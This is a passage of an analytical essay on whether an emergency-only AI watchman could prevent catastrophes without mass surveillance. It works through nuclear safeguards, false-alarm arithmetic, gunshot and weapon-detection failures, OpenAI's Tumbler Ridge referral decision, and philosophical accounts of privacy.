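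For plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, the one-month goal fails the timing condition, because the gap alone is three or four times the conversion time of 7 to 10 days. Cochran finds this puzzling. He considers the conversion estimate reasonable, because by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that diplomatic pressure would take longer than a month, so governments might fail to stop the bomb even if inspectors raised the alarm at once. An AI that could recognise the theft in a day and recover the material in two would need to look only once a week if conversion took ten days, or every four days if it took seven.

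Late detection would matter more for an emergency-only AI than it does for the IAEA. The agency's safeguards also aim to deter, and most governments have a lot to lose if inspectors expose them. Exposure would not deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even if it ruined them too, so an AI facing them would have to rely on interception alone.

The exception for spent fuel shows how broader observation can make up for less frequent inspections. A state can extract plutonium from spent fuel only by reprocessing it chemically. In states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities, it lengthened the goal from three months to a year, on the assumption that it would probably notice secret preparations for reprocessing. Noticing them earlier gives the agency more lead time, so inspectors can visit the reactors less often. But the agency has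 to look beyond the reactors to find such preparations, and it now uses satellite images, environmental samples and public information. Larrimore mentions the awkward question of how often to repeat this wider search, which conversion times do little to answer.

More frequent visits also help little if the inspectors cannot measure precisely enough. The books of a reprocessing plant never balance exactly, and Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the fuel that passes through. He writes that at a large plant, a state could remove a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month and hide the loss within that discrepancy. He also thinks a bomb needs only about an eighth of the material the agency assumes, which would require even more precise measurements.

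Even so, the inspectorate is small for a system that protects the whole world. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace reports that the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, or about six a day. The agency can manage with so few because plutonium and enriched uranium are found in relatively few places.

### Sensors that cover the planet

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The organization preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network to detect tests. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the organization had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories.

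CTBTO describes a network with four types of sensor. 170 seismic stations will measure shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations will pick up sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations will pick up waves in the air too low for people to hear. These stations can detect and locate an explosion. Another 80 stations will sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of those will also sample it for radioactive gases. These samples can show that the explosion was nuclear. A secure network carries the data to a centre for analysis, and states are to receive both the data and the results (CTBTO, 2025).

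The stations already in operation supply data in real time, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. They have also picked up earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and whale song. The network shows that a machine can monitor nearly the whole world nearly all the time while collecting almost no information about individual people.

The network can do this because a nuclear explosion makes the ground shake thousands of kilometres away. Someone growing a virus in a flask causes no comparable disturbance. The network also detects an explosion only after it has happened. That is early enough to enforce a ban on testing, and it may give years of warning that a country is developing a nuclear arsenal, but it would be useless for stopping an attack on a city with a bomb of an untested design, like the one used on Hiroshima.

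### Watching only scarce materials and facilities

An AI could follow the IAEA's example and observe only the materials and facilities that a catastrophe requires. A weekly look at 10,000 sites comes to 520,000 looks a year. Checking everyone every three hours would require more than that every second. Building a large facility also takes months or years, so the lead time would usually be long.

Forethought expects its nightwatchman to work partly in this way. It would audit large industrial facilities. It would also audit how people use computing power, so that nobody could build a superintelligence able to interfere with it. But an observer cannot always tell from outside what a facility is doing. Forethought gives the example of two traders, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run "hedonium", which is roughly matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible,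 in exchange for Andy running digital copies of Earl. Andy could cheat by running hedonium instead, because the two kinds of computer would plausibly look much the same from space.

A data centre training a rival superintelligence may look the same from outside as one storing holiday photographs. To tell them apart, the AI would have to examine the computation itself and perhaps a great deal of private data, so watching fewer places does not guarantee that it would learn less about people.

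This approach fails against catastrophes whose ingredients are everywhere, like the glass and batteries of Bostrom's easy nukes. Bostrom notes that restrictions also fail when too many parts of the economy need the material. Controlling suppliers can also become less effective over time. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA works only while people cannot easily make it themselves.

Secrecy can defeat the approach even when the material is scarce. For decades the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states declared to it. It began looking for undeclared ones as well after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991. In 1997 its board approved an agreement, which states may choose to join, that gives inspectors more information and access. Hidden plants can still be very hard to find. Cochran quotes analyst Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able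 to make 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts. It would probably use less than 100 kilowatts of power and would normally release very little into the air.

To be sure of finding such a plant, an AI would have to search many ordinary buildings or track all the uranium and centrifuge parts that someone might send there. Tracking is less intrusive, but it works only if the AI starts with a complete inventory. The inventory would omit any stock that someone hid before monitoring began. The AI would also have to know which materials and facilities mattered, so it would miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

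### An AI that waits for a call

A more drastic alternative is to leave the AI dormant, observing nothing, until people notice trouble and call it. This would be enough for some catastrophes. Thousands of people would see an army gathering at a border, and doctors would probably report a strange new disease in time to contain it.

If the AI stayed dormant until someone called it, the gap between looks in the timing condition would become the time until somebody noticed the danger and called. The AI might also take longer to recognize the danger, because after years of dormancy it would not know what was normal. If a caller reported something odd at a laboratory, it would first have to find out what the laboratory usually did. Good records would help, but then someone else would have to do the watching while the AI was dormant.

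An AI of this kind fails against secret plots, because the only people who know about them don't want to call it. If five people were making a pathogen in a rented laboratory, the AI might hear of it only if one of them had a change of heart. That becomes more likely as the number of plotters grows, so the method is weakest against someone working alone, which is the case that worries Bostrom most.

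An AI that waits to be called may also be called too late. The extreme case is vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming because light from the expanding bubble would arrive no earlier than the bubble itself. More ordinary disasters, such as a bomb that someone assembles in a kitchen in an afternoon, can also leave no time for a call. For a similar reason, Forethought puts a nightwatchman on every probe instead of relying on help from other galaxies. It adds that even neighbours who learned of an attack might prefer to strengthen their own defences instead of helping.

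In other cases there is plenty of time, but the victims cannot call for help. A government carrying out a genocide can cut the telephone lines and keep journalists away from the camps. Forethought worries about a distant civilization that creates suffering on an astronomical scale, which outsiders might be powerless to stop. Animals or digital minds might have no way to call in the first place. The designers could have the AI wake whenever a regular "all is well" message failed to arrive. That would deal with a cut line, but the perpetrators could send the message themselves.

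The AI would also have to protect itself while dormant. Someone might disable its hardware, block incoming calls or build a more powerful rival. Sensors on its own machinery and communications could guard against the first two dangers with little intrusion on anyone's privacy. To detect a rival, it would have to monitor computing facilities all the time, so it could not be completely dormant.

A mixed system could monitor scarce materials and facilities, including those for computing, and rely on people to report everything else. It would probably detect an enrichment plant that depended on monitored uranium supplies, and somebody would tell it about an invasion. It would miss a lone attacker making a fast-spreading pathogen from common ingredients, and could then contain the outbreak only if doctors noticed it early enough.

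## False alarms and the investigations behind rare interventions

To catch a lone attacker who works with common ingredients, an AI would have to examine ordinary people. Because almost all of them are harmless, even an excellent test would flag far more innocent people than plotters. An AI that rarely used force could still spend most of its time investigating people who had done nothing wrong.

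### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose that one person in a million is plotting a catastrophe, in line with Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual. At that base rate, the share of people who really are a threat, a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 plotters. Suppose also that the AI's test is right 99.9 per cent of the time, for plotters and non-plotters alike. If the AI tests everyone once, it catches 7,992 plotters and misses 8. It also flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

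In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of plotters the test catches and f is the share of innocent people it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A test that caught every plotter would barely improve the result, because the 8 million false alarms would remain. Reducing f helps much more. If the test wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, about half of its flags would be correct.

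The example overstates the AI's accuracy by assuming that everyone in the residual is plotting at the same time. If only one in a hundred of them were preparing an attack, there would be 80 plotters alongside the same 8 million false alarms, and one flag in 100,000 would be correct.

It also assumes a single round of testing, but an AI that guards against new plots must keep testing. Suppose it has a much better false-alarm rate of one in a million per person per day. It would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day, or 2.9 million a year, and someone who lived to 80 would have about a 3 per cent chance of setting off at least one. If it tested everyone every three hours with the same error rate per test, it would raise 64,000 false alarms a day. To raise only one a year worldwide while testing each person once a day, it could make no more than about one error in three trillion tests.

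These errors would fall mostly on people such as chemistry teachers, pest controllers and thriller writers, who would set off the test repeatedly. The AI could remember that it had cleared them, but only by keeping files on them, and someone it had cleared might start plotting later.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Locking up everyone flagged by the 99.9 per cent test would imprison ten times as many innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter.

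### Checking in stages

The obvious way to avoid acting on a false alarm is to check again, in stages, before intervening. The officers in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon do this and arrest only the small fraction of people who ignore repeated warnings.

Suppose the AI works through similar stages after the 99.9 per cent test. Each further check clears 99 per cent of the innocent people who reach it, and mistakenly clears 1 per cent of the plotters:

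| Stage | Innocent people who reach it | Plotters who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer look | 8 million | 7,992 |
| Questioning | 80,000 | 7,912 |
| Inspection | 800 | 7,833 |
| Force | 8 | 7,755 |

The AI now uses force on 8 innocent people instead of 8 million, but 245 plotters escape instead of 8, because every check gives them another chance to look harmless. If one plotter can kill billions, the reduction in false alarms isn't worth the additional escapes. The AI could catch more plotters by clearing people less readily or by continuing to watch those it had cleared, but either would intrude more on innocent people.

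The table also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. If the AI flags a woman because of the chemicals in her shed, another look at them will probably raise the same suspicion. A further check helps only if it adds new information, such as what is in the jars, what she says the chemicals are for, or what she has written to her friends. Each check therefore tends to intrude more on her privacy than the one before.

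Every stage is an intrusion, even if the AI never reaches the last one. A closer look might mean reading years of her messages without her knowledge. If the AI questioned her, she would learn that something had been watching, and she might be more guarded afterwards about what she bought or wrote. An inspection would bring a stranger or a machine into her home. A tally of the AI's forcible interventions would include none of these intrusions.

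Questioning a suspect takes up some of the time left to prevent a catastrophe, and it can alert a real plotter, who may then hide the evidence or strike early. An AI might therefore prefer to search in secret, but then an innocent person would have no chance to explain.

### Gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York

Police in many American cities use ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that picks up suspected gunfire. Software classifies each sound, and a company employee reviews it, usually within a minute. Police respond only if the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot.

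*OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts that had passed this review between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 per cent. Excluding the more than 8,000 alerts with no recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 per cent. Only 2.1 per cent of the alerts matched a documented police stop, though a keyword search found 1,366 other stops that may have been connected. WBEZ (2024) reports that an earlier study by the MacArthur Justice Center at Northwestern University found that nearly 86 per cent of deployments led to no formal report of any crime.

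These figures do not prove that nine alerts in ten were false, because someone can fire a gun and drive away before the police arrive, leaving no casings and nobody hurt. The inspector general's office said it was studying how useful the alerts were to the police, not how accurate the technology was.

New York's records distinguish between alerts that police could not confirm and alerts they found to be wrong. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13 per cent, and determined that 47 were unfounded, for instance because someone had set off firecrackers. They could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. In the eight months sampled, police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of each month's alerts as shootings.

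Police spent about 427 hours in June investigating the alerts they did not confirm. Unconfirmed alerts took 32 minutes on average and unfounded ones took 20, perhaps because officers can stop looking once they find another cause, such as firecrackers.

The contract with ShotSpotter instead requires a score of at least 90 per cent, which the city calculates by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings. A false alert therefore raises the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, which gave it a score of 78 per cent. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90 per cent without the system detecting any more shootings. Judging an emergency-only AI solely by the catastrophes it missed would give it the same incentive to raise false alarms.

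The police department disputes the auditors' measure. It argues that later evidence may confirm more of the shootings and that the alerts bring officers to the scene faster. In June 2023, police reached the scene of an alert 98 seconds sooner, on average, than they did after an emergency call about shots fired outdoors. Nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so an AI that waited for people to report trouble would have missed them.

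The hypothetical AI's 8,000 false alarms a day would also be a lower rate per person than New York evidently tolerates. The city had 818 alerts in June that police did not confirm, or about 27 a day among a little over 8 million people. That is roughly three a day per million residents, compared with one per million people for the AI. But most of New York's alerts send officers to a street corner to look for casings, and a suspected plot to kill billions would probably bring a more drastic response against a particular person.

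Even an unconfirmed gunshot alert can affect people who live nearby. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. Sending armed police after a suspected shooter is dangerous whether or not the alert is right. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that one alert led to the fatal police shooting of a 13-year-old boy in March 2021.

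### A weapon alert at a school

Checking alerts in stages protects people only if each stage waits for the one before it. Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff are supposed to review every alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts only for information.

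At 7.04 pm on 20 October 2025, the system sent an alert about a student at Kenwood High School who was holding an empty bag of chips. Reviewers had cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7.23. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the officers made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

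Maryland's education inspector general investigated and found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, the Baltimore Banner reports, although a company spokesperson blamed how the bag was lit. The principal had been zooming in on the image on a phone, which could hide the text message announcing the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people should receive alerts.

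The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required notifying the police. The review stage must therefore have spared many students a visit from officers. In this case, officers still came, although the review reached the right answer within two minutes. The student, who is Black, is now in therapy and avoids the benches where it happened. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, but his grandfather questioned whether the principal would have contacted the police if the student and his teammates had been white.

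A few weeks later, another alert sent police to Parkville High School, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Officers searched the building while staff moved students, but found no weapon.

### A chatbot user OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account eight months earlier. According to a letter from an OpenAI vice-president to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a report to the police. They did not contact the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

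The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's threshold for alerting police is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI не уведомява полицията за тревожните въпроси на убиеца от Канада* (2026), by the Bulgarian outlet Евроком, the suspect had spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some urged the company's leaders to act.

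OpenAI had a reason to set a high threshold for police referrals. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a criticism of the company by the law firm Edelson, says OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The Kenwood incident makes that worry easy to understand.

O'Leary writes that the company has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means or timing, and that it would report the same account today. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) relays the company's claim, but the company gave no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how many of those people were dangerous. Judging the old threshold fairly would also require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

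Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has reason to present itself favorably. British Columbia is suing the company for allegedly failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

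There were other warning signs outside the banned account. Евроком reports that the killer had built a simulation of a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and that police had once temporarily removed guns from the family home. OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account only after the killer's name became public. Together, these facts are more alarming than the chats alone. But to connect them in time, someone would have needed access to the chats, games and police records of a great many people, without yet knowing whose mattered. Even then, a referral might not have prevented the attack, since the local police already knew the killer.

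### Whether a superintelligence would avoid these mistakes

A superintelligence would presumably recognise a bag of chips, and it would not lose track of its own cancelled alert. The arithmetic allows its false-alarm rate to be extremely low. If it tested everyone once a day and made one error per trillion tests, it would raise about three false alarms a year worldwide. Someone who expects such accuracy can reasonably say that the records of gunshot detectors and school cameras have little bearing on a superintelligence.

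However, intelligence cannot extract information that the observations do not contain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if guilty / chance of the evidence if innocent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose everyone who plans to make a pathogen at home buys a fermenter, nutrient broth and air filters, and one innocent person in 10,000 buys the same things to brew beer or grow mushrooms. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000. If there is one plotter per million people, these purchases raise the odds that a buyer is a plotter from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Worldwide, there would be 8,000 plotters among 800,000 hobbyists. If their purchases were identical, no observer, however intelligent, could distinguish them using purchase records alone.

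To become about 99 per cent sure of its suspects, the AI would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Testing what was growing in the fermenters might provide it, if the test caught every plotter and gave a false positive for only one hobbyist in 10,000. But the AI would have to sample all 800,000 hobbyists' fermenters, and the test would still implicate 80 innocent people.

The limit is real, but nobody knows how soon a superintelligence would reach it. Two people's purchases are rarely identical, so the AI might notice that brewers buy more in the autumn, or that someone has ordered broth for months but never a bottle. But plotters would adapt by buying bottles too.

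Deeper observation does not have to cover everyone either. The 800,000 hobbyists are only 0.01 per cent of the world's population, and a sample from a fermenter reveals much less about its owner than a year of messages would. An AI that knew which physical sign to look for could be much more accurate with only a modest loss of privacy.

This works less well when the plotter and the innocent person do the same physical things for different reasons. A scientist studying a dangerous virus for a vaccine might grow the same virus as one who means to release it. A sample from the flask would not distinguish them, so the AI would need evidence of intent, which is mostly in what people say and write. Conversations can also mislead, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent or nuance. A more intelligent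 AI would misunderstand less, but even a perfect reading cannot reveal a decision that someone has not yet made. The Tumbler Ridge killer may not yet have had a plan when OpenAI banned the killer's account, eight months before the attack.

Instead of investigating further, the AI could wait until the two scientists behaved differently, perhaps when one carried a flask out of the laboratory. Waiting would reduce false alarms without the AI having to open anyone's letters, but the AI would have less time to act and would have to keep watching both scientists.

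People would also have trouble checking whether the AI was as accurate as its builders hoped. New York's auditors could compare alerts with shell casings, victims and witnesses, but if an AI stopped plots at an early stage, no attack would occur to confirm its judgement. A confiscated fermenter might look much the same whether its owner had planned to brew beer or grow a pathogen to start a pandemic. To find out which, an auditor would have to read the same private messages the AI had read.

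## Whether machine observation without action is surveillance

An auditor who reads a woman's private messages plainly intrudes on her, even if the messages clear her of suspicion. It is less clear that anyone intrudes if only an AI reads them and it neither reports nor acts on what it reads. Defenders of automated surveillance have long argued that nobody does. Defenders of an emergency-only AI would have to rely on that argument more heavily than any government has, because the AI would observe far more and report far less.

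An AI's observation can count as surveillance even if the AI never acts on what it sees. The sociologist David Lyon defined surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details, for purposes such as influence, management, protection or direction. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, quote the philosopher Kevin Macnish, who defined mass surveillance as the automated collection and processing of people's data, whether or not those people are liable for surveillance. Neither definition requires a human watcher, a report or an intervention. An AI that scanned everyone's purchases for signs of a plot would be conducting mass surveillance even if it never found one.

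Calling machine observation surveillance settles little, because surveillance in this sense can be harmless or even welcome. A hospital bedside monitor systematically tracks a patient's personal details to protect him. Macnish himself thinks automated mass surveillance can leave people's privacy intact. Most people who ask whether a silent machine is watching them want to know whether they have lost anything, and that depends on what privacy is.

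### Access and control

The two most popular philosophical accounts of privacy disagree about information that someone holds but has not looked at. On the access account, a person loses privacy only when someone learns something private about her. On the control account, she loses it when she no longer controls who could learn such things.

The dispute gained practical importance in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the American and British intelligence agencies NSA and GCHQ were collecting internet and phone data in bulk. Critics called this a vast invasion of privacy, while the agencies saw no invasion until an analyst opened a record. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, suggests that the critics were assuming the control account and the agencies the access account. He agrees with the agencies about what privacy is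 but disagrees that the collection was harmless.

In Macnish's main example, a man leaves his diary in a coffee shop, returns half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. If the stranger kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it, Macnish thinks the man has lost no privacy, although the diary was out of his control. If she read it, he has lost privacy even if she never uses what she learned. A stranger who never opened the diary could still pretend that she had and demand £100,000 for her silence. The man would then keep his privacy but lose his security, which Macnish considers a greater harm than her reading the diary with no consequences.

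Losing control is also risky because one person can then make decisions whose consequences fall on another. While the man has his diary, he decides what happens to it and bears the consequences. Once the stranger has it, she can sell it to a newspaper and keep the money, while he suffers the embarrassment. Macnish takes this way of sorting risks, by who decides, who benefits and who bears the consequences, from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Macnish adds that someone who cannot tell whether a government has read her data will prudently act as if it had, perhaps by staying away from a lawful protest.

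Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, defend the control account. They focus on violations of the right to privacy, which differ from reductions in privacy. A woman who invites strangers to observe her at home has less privacy, but the strangers have not violated her right to it.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objects to the control account with the example of a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. People nearby lose control over whether he looks at them, but he violates nobody's right to privacy until he points the device at a house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply by distinguishing two kinds of control. A person has "republican control" over information only if nobody else is able to get it, and "negative control" if she can stop anyone who tries. The neighbour's invention ends her republican control, but she keeps her negative control until he tries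 to look.

By their definition, which rests on this distinction, an agent violates a person's right to privacy if and only if the agent is responsible for an action through which that person involuntarily loses negative control over access to her personal information. The access account also requires that somebody actually gets the information.

To choose between the access and control accounts, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt imagine that Smith secretly taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, who happens to be away for several months. Jones makes no calls, so Smith hears nothing. They think Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy, which the access account cannot explain. They present this as one reason to prefer the control account, but allow that other reasons may outweigh it.

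The example is less decisive than they suggest, because Macnish has an answer to a very similar one. In it, a spy aims a laser microphone at a couple's window but hears only music, because the couple have pointed loudspeakers at the glass. Macnish thinks the spy has done wrong by trying to violate their privacy but has not succeeded, and he could say the same of Smith.

The choice of account matters a great deal for bulk collection. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt hold that the NSA violates people's rights by storing their data, because people can no longer prevent anyone at the agency from reading it. On the access account, the stored data resembles the unopened diary, but an AI that searches the data for plots opens the diary. Macnish assumed in 2018 that a reader would be human and left automated systems for later discussion. He conceded that if a machine's search counts as access, then even on his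 account the agencies had violated privacy on a gross scale, since they presumably searched everything they collected.

### Posner's claim that machines cannot invade privacy

The best-known argument that a machine's search does not count as surveillance comes from the American judge Richard Posner. The NSA had been monitoring people in the United States outside the procedures of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) denied that this and similar programmes gravely threatened civil liberties. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers first sift the data for names, addresses, phone numbers and other items that may have intelligence value. Posner argued that this sifting protects privacy because it keeps most private data from any intelligence officer, and the computer "is not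 a sentient being".

Posner was also relaxed about the data that officers do read. He recognised only one valid objection, that officials might use it to blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He thought this unlikely because the American government leaked so much that the public would find out.

Prosecutors had used similar reasoning a decade earlier. In *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an essay in The Nation, the philosopher Samir Chopra recalls that hackers routed attacks through Harvard's email system in 1995. Federal prosecutors obtained a wiretap order to inspect all the email on the university's network for data that met specific criteria. The US attorney maintained that reading millions of messages this way had not violated the users' privacy.

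Posner's argument is persuasive for the kind of search he describes. A program that looks for one phone number in a billion messages compares strings of digits and processes a love letter the same way as a gas bill. Anyone who thinks such a program invades privacy would have to say the same of a spam filter.

His comparison with human readers is weaker. Sifting does mean that officers never see most messages, but without computers no agency could have gone through a billion of them, so most of the people in the database would probably not have been observed at all. In *Peeping HALs*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo says AI has usually threatened privacy in this way, by replacing humans at some stage of observation and so allowing observation on a larger scale.

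### An AI that understands what it reads

Posner's remark about sentience also conflates experience (the capacity to feel or perceive anything) with understanding (the capacity to grasp what a message means). Computers had neither in 2005, so he did not need to say which one mattered.

Elliott and Soifer reach a conclusion close to his, basing it on whether the observer understands what it sees. They think people value privacy for its own sake because they care how others see them. Someone who wants to seem witty tells jokes, watches whether anyone laughs and adjusts her opinion of herself. She can shape how others see her only because they know less about her than she does. A neighbour who peers through her window interferes with this, but the neighbour's cat doesn't, because it attaches no meaning to what it sees. Elliott and Soifer consider AI systems more like the cat than the neighbour.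 She might still be refused a mortgage because of an algorithm, but they class that as harm to her security rather than her privacy.

They were writing in 2022 about systems that build statistical profiles of consumers. An emergency-only AI would need abilities that no cat has. It must work out what people are trying to do if it is to recognise a kind of plot that nobody has listed. To clear a virologist working on a vaccine, it would have to follow her emails to colleagues, realise that her remark about ending the world was a joke, and judge whether a quarrel with her employer had made her bitter. It would then have formed a view of her, perhaps a more accurate one than her husband's. By the test of understanding, being watched by this system would be like being watched by the cat's owner.

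Elliott and Soifer could reply that they also describe the relevant kind of meaning as including something of the observer's own reaction. An AI might understand the quarrel perfectly and think no worse of anyone for it. At least one observer would then know as much about the virologist as she knows about herself, but she would not have lost anyone's respect.

Anonymity would not help her much either. Elliott and Soifer point out that information from AI systems often cannot be tied to a particular person. They compare this to a modest woman who has to cross a public place with only a small towel, and who might do best to wrap it around her head so that nobody who saw her body would know whose it was. An AI has to identify a plotter to stop them, so it could at most hide people's names from others.

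In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) offer two terms for the disagreement. "Weak access" is the mere acquisition of personal information, as by a security camera. "Strong access" requires an observer who perceives or understands the information. They mention two views of what makes an observer capable of strong access. If understanding is enough, AI systems may have it relatively soon. If it takes consciousness, meaning subjective experience, that is perhaps less likely soon, though still possible.

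Register and colleagues warn that people may lose the ability to be alone if AI systems have strong access and are everywhere. Systems without strong access might even increase privacy in some settings, provided nobody else can get at what they collect. For example, a patient could get advice from an AI therapist without anyone having heard the problem.

Posner's conclusion could therefore hold even if machines become very capable, as long as privacy depends on consciousness and the machines have none. This position is coherent, because someone who objects to being seen because she doesn't want to be present in another mind has no reason to object to a machine that isn't conscious. But privacy in this sense protects her from very little. Suppose two AIs read her letters, draw the same conclusions about her marriage and would send the same robot to her door, but only one of them has experiences.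 It would be odd to tell her that only one of them had read her letters. Nobody currently has a reliable way to find out which one has experiences, either.

Chopra's *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* (2014) avoids the question by proposing that the law treat smart programs as the agents of whoever deploys them, which he thinks would protect privacy better. Under agency law, what an employee learns on the job generally counts as known to the employer, so an intelligence service could not defend itself by saying that only its computer had read the mail. The proposal does not fit an emergency-only AI well. If the AI answered to nobody, the law would have no employer to whom it could attribute the AI's knowledge. If a treaty organisation deployed the AI, the organisation would count as knowing everyone's secrets, even though the designers meant to keep those secrets from it.

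### The perfect voyeur

Someone could accept that the AI understands people's messages and still deny that it harms those people by reading them. When one person reads another's diary, much of the damage comes later, when the reader gossips about it or treats the writer differently. An AI that had no curiosity, told nobody and kept no memory of what it read would do neither.

In *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism* (2009), the philosopher Tony Doyle argues that there is nothing wrong with a "perfect voyeur", who secretly watches or listens to other people without anyone ever discovering or publicising it. He concludes that Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor all fail to show that this is wrong. He does think that voyeurism can do grave harm once someone detects or publicises it, and to that extent he would punish it severely. If he is right about a voyeur, who presumably enjoys watching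 and remembers what he saw, a disinterested machine should be even easier to excuse.

Elliott and Soifer use the same voyeur to argue that privacy matters independently of security. He never harms the people he observes, but Elliott and Soifer think he still violates their privacy. Boonin (2017) doubts that such watching is harmless. He discusses Gerald Foos, a motel owner who spied on his guests and told the writer Gay Talese that this was harmless because they were unaware of it. Boonin thinks Foos was relying on the adage that what people don't know can't hurt them, and he rejects it. The adage has the awkward implication that a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him is no worse off than a man whose wife and friends love him, as long as they hide it until he dies.

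Doyle acknowledges that the intuition against the perfect voyeur is stubborn. He could explain it by saying that real voyeurs always risk discovery, so people's moral reactions may not adjust to a case with no risk. This explanation works less well for the despised husband, because what seems bad for him is how the others regard him, whether or not he might find out. But that is an objection to contempt, and it would not apply to a machine that regards nobody with contempt or relish.

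Even if Doyle is right, his argument covers only a perfect voyeur, one whom nobody discovers. Great powers that built a night watchman by treaty could hardly keep it secret, and in the Polish example the watchman itself tells Russia what it has seen. People would know that it could be reading their messages, and some would write more guardedly. Tegmark's protector god comes closer to the perfect voyeur because it hides, but it also acts on what it learns. If people found out about it, they would suffer the kind of harm for which Doyle would punish a voyeur, and its secrecy would have denied them any chance to agree to it.

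Scale also matters. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg imagined an old woman, Mrs Aremac, who spends her days watching the street from her third-floor flat. He argued that she does no harm, so a security camera with the same view would do none either. Philosophy Now's *Surveillance Ethics* objects that a real camera belongs to a system of millions of cameras, operators and programs, and asks readers to picture six million old ladies who each keep a log. One log shows who passed a particular window, but six million combined could show where almost anyone went and whom they met. An emergency-only AI would hold the equivalent of all the logs at once, so the harmlessness of any single view is little evidence that the AI's observation would be harmless.

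### Where courts have drawn the line

Courts have decided similar questions about drug-sniffing dogs. A friend of Chopra's who read the essay in The Nation made this comparison, writing that people consider a dog's sniff less harmful than a search by human hands.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had let a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage at a New York airport. The Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search, because it did not require opening the bags and could reveal only whether they contained drugs. The traveller still won his case because the agents had kept his bags for too long.

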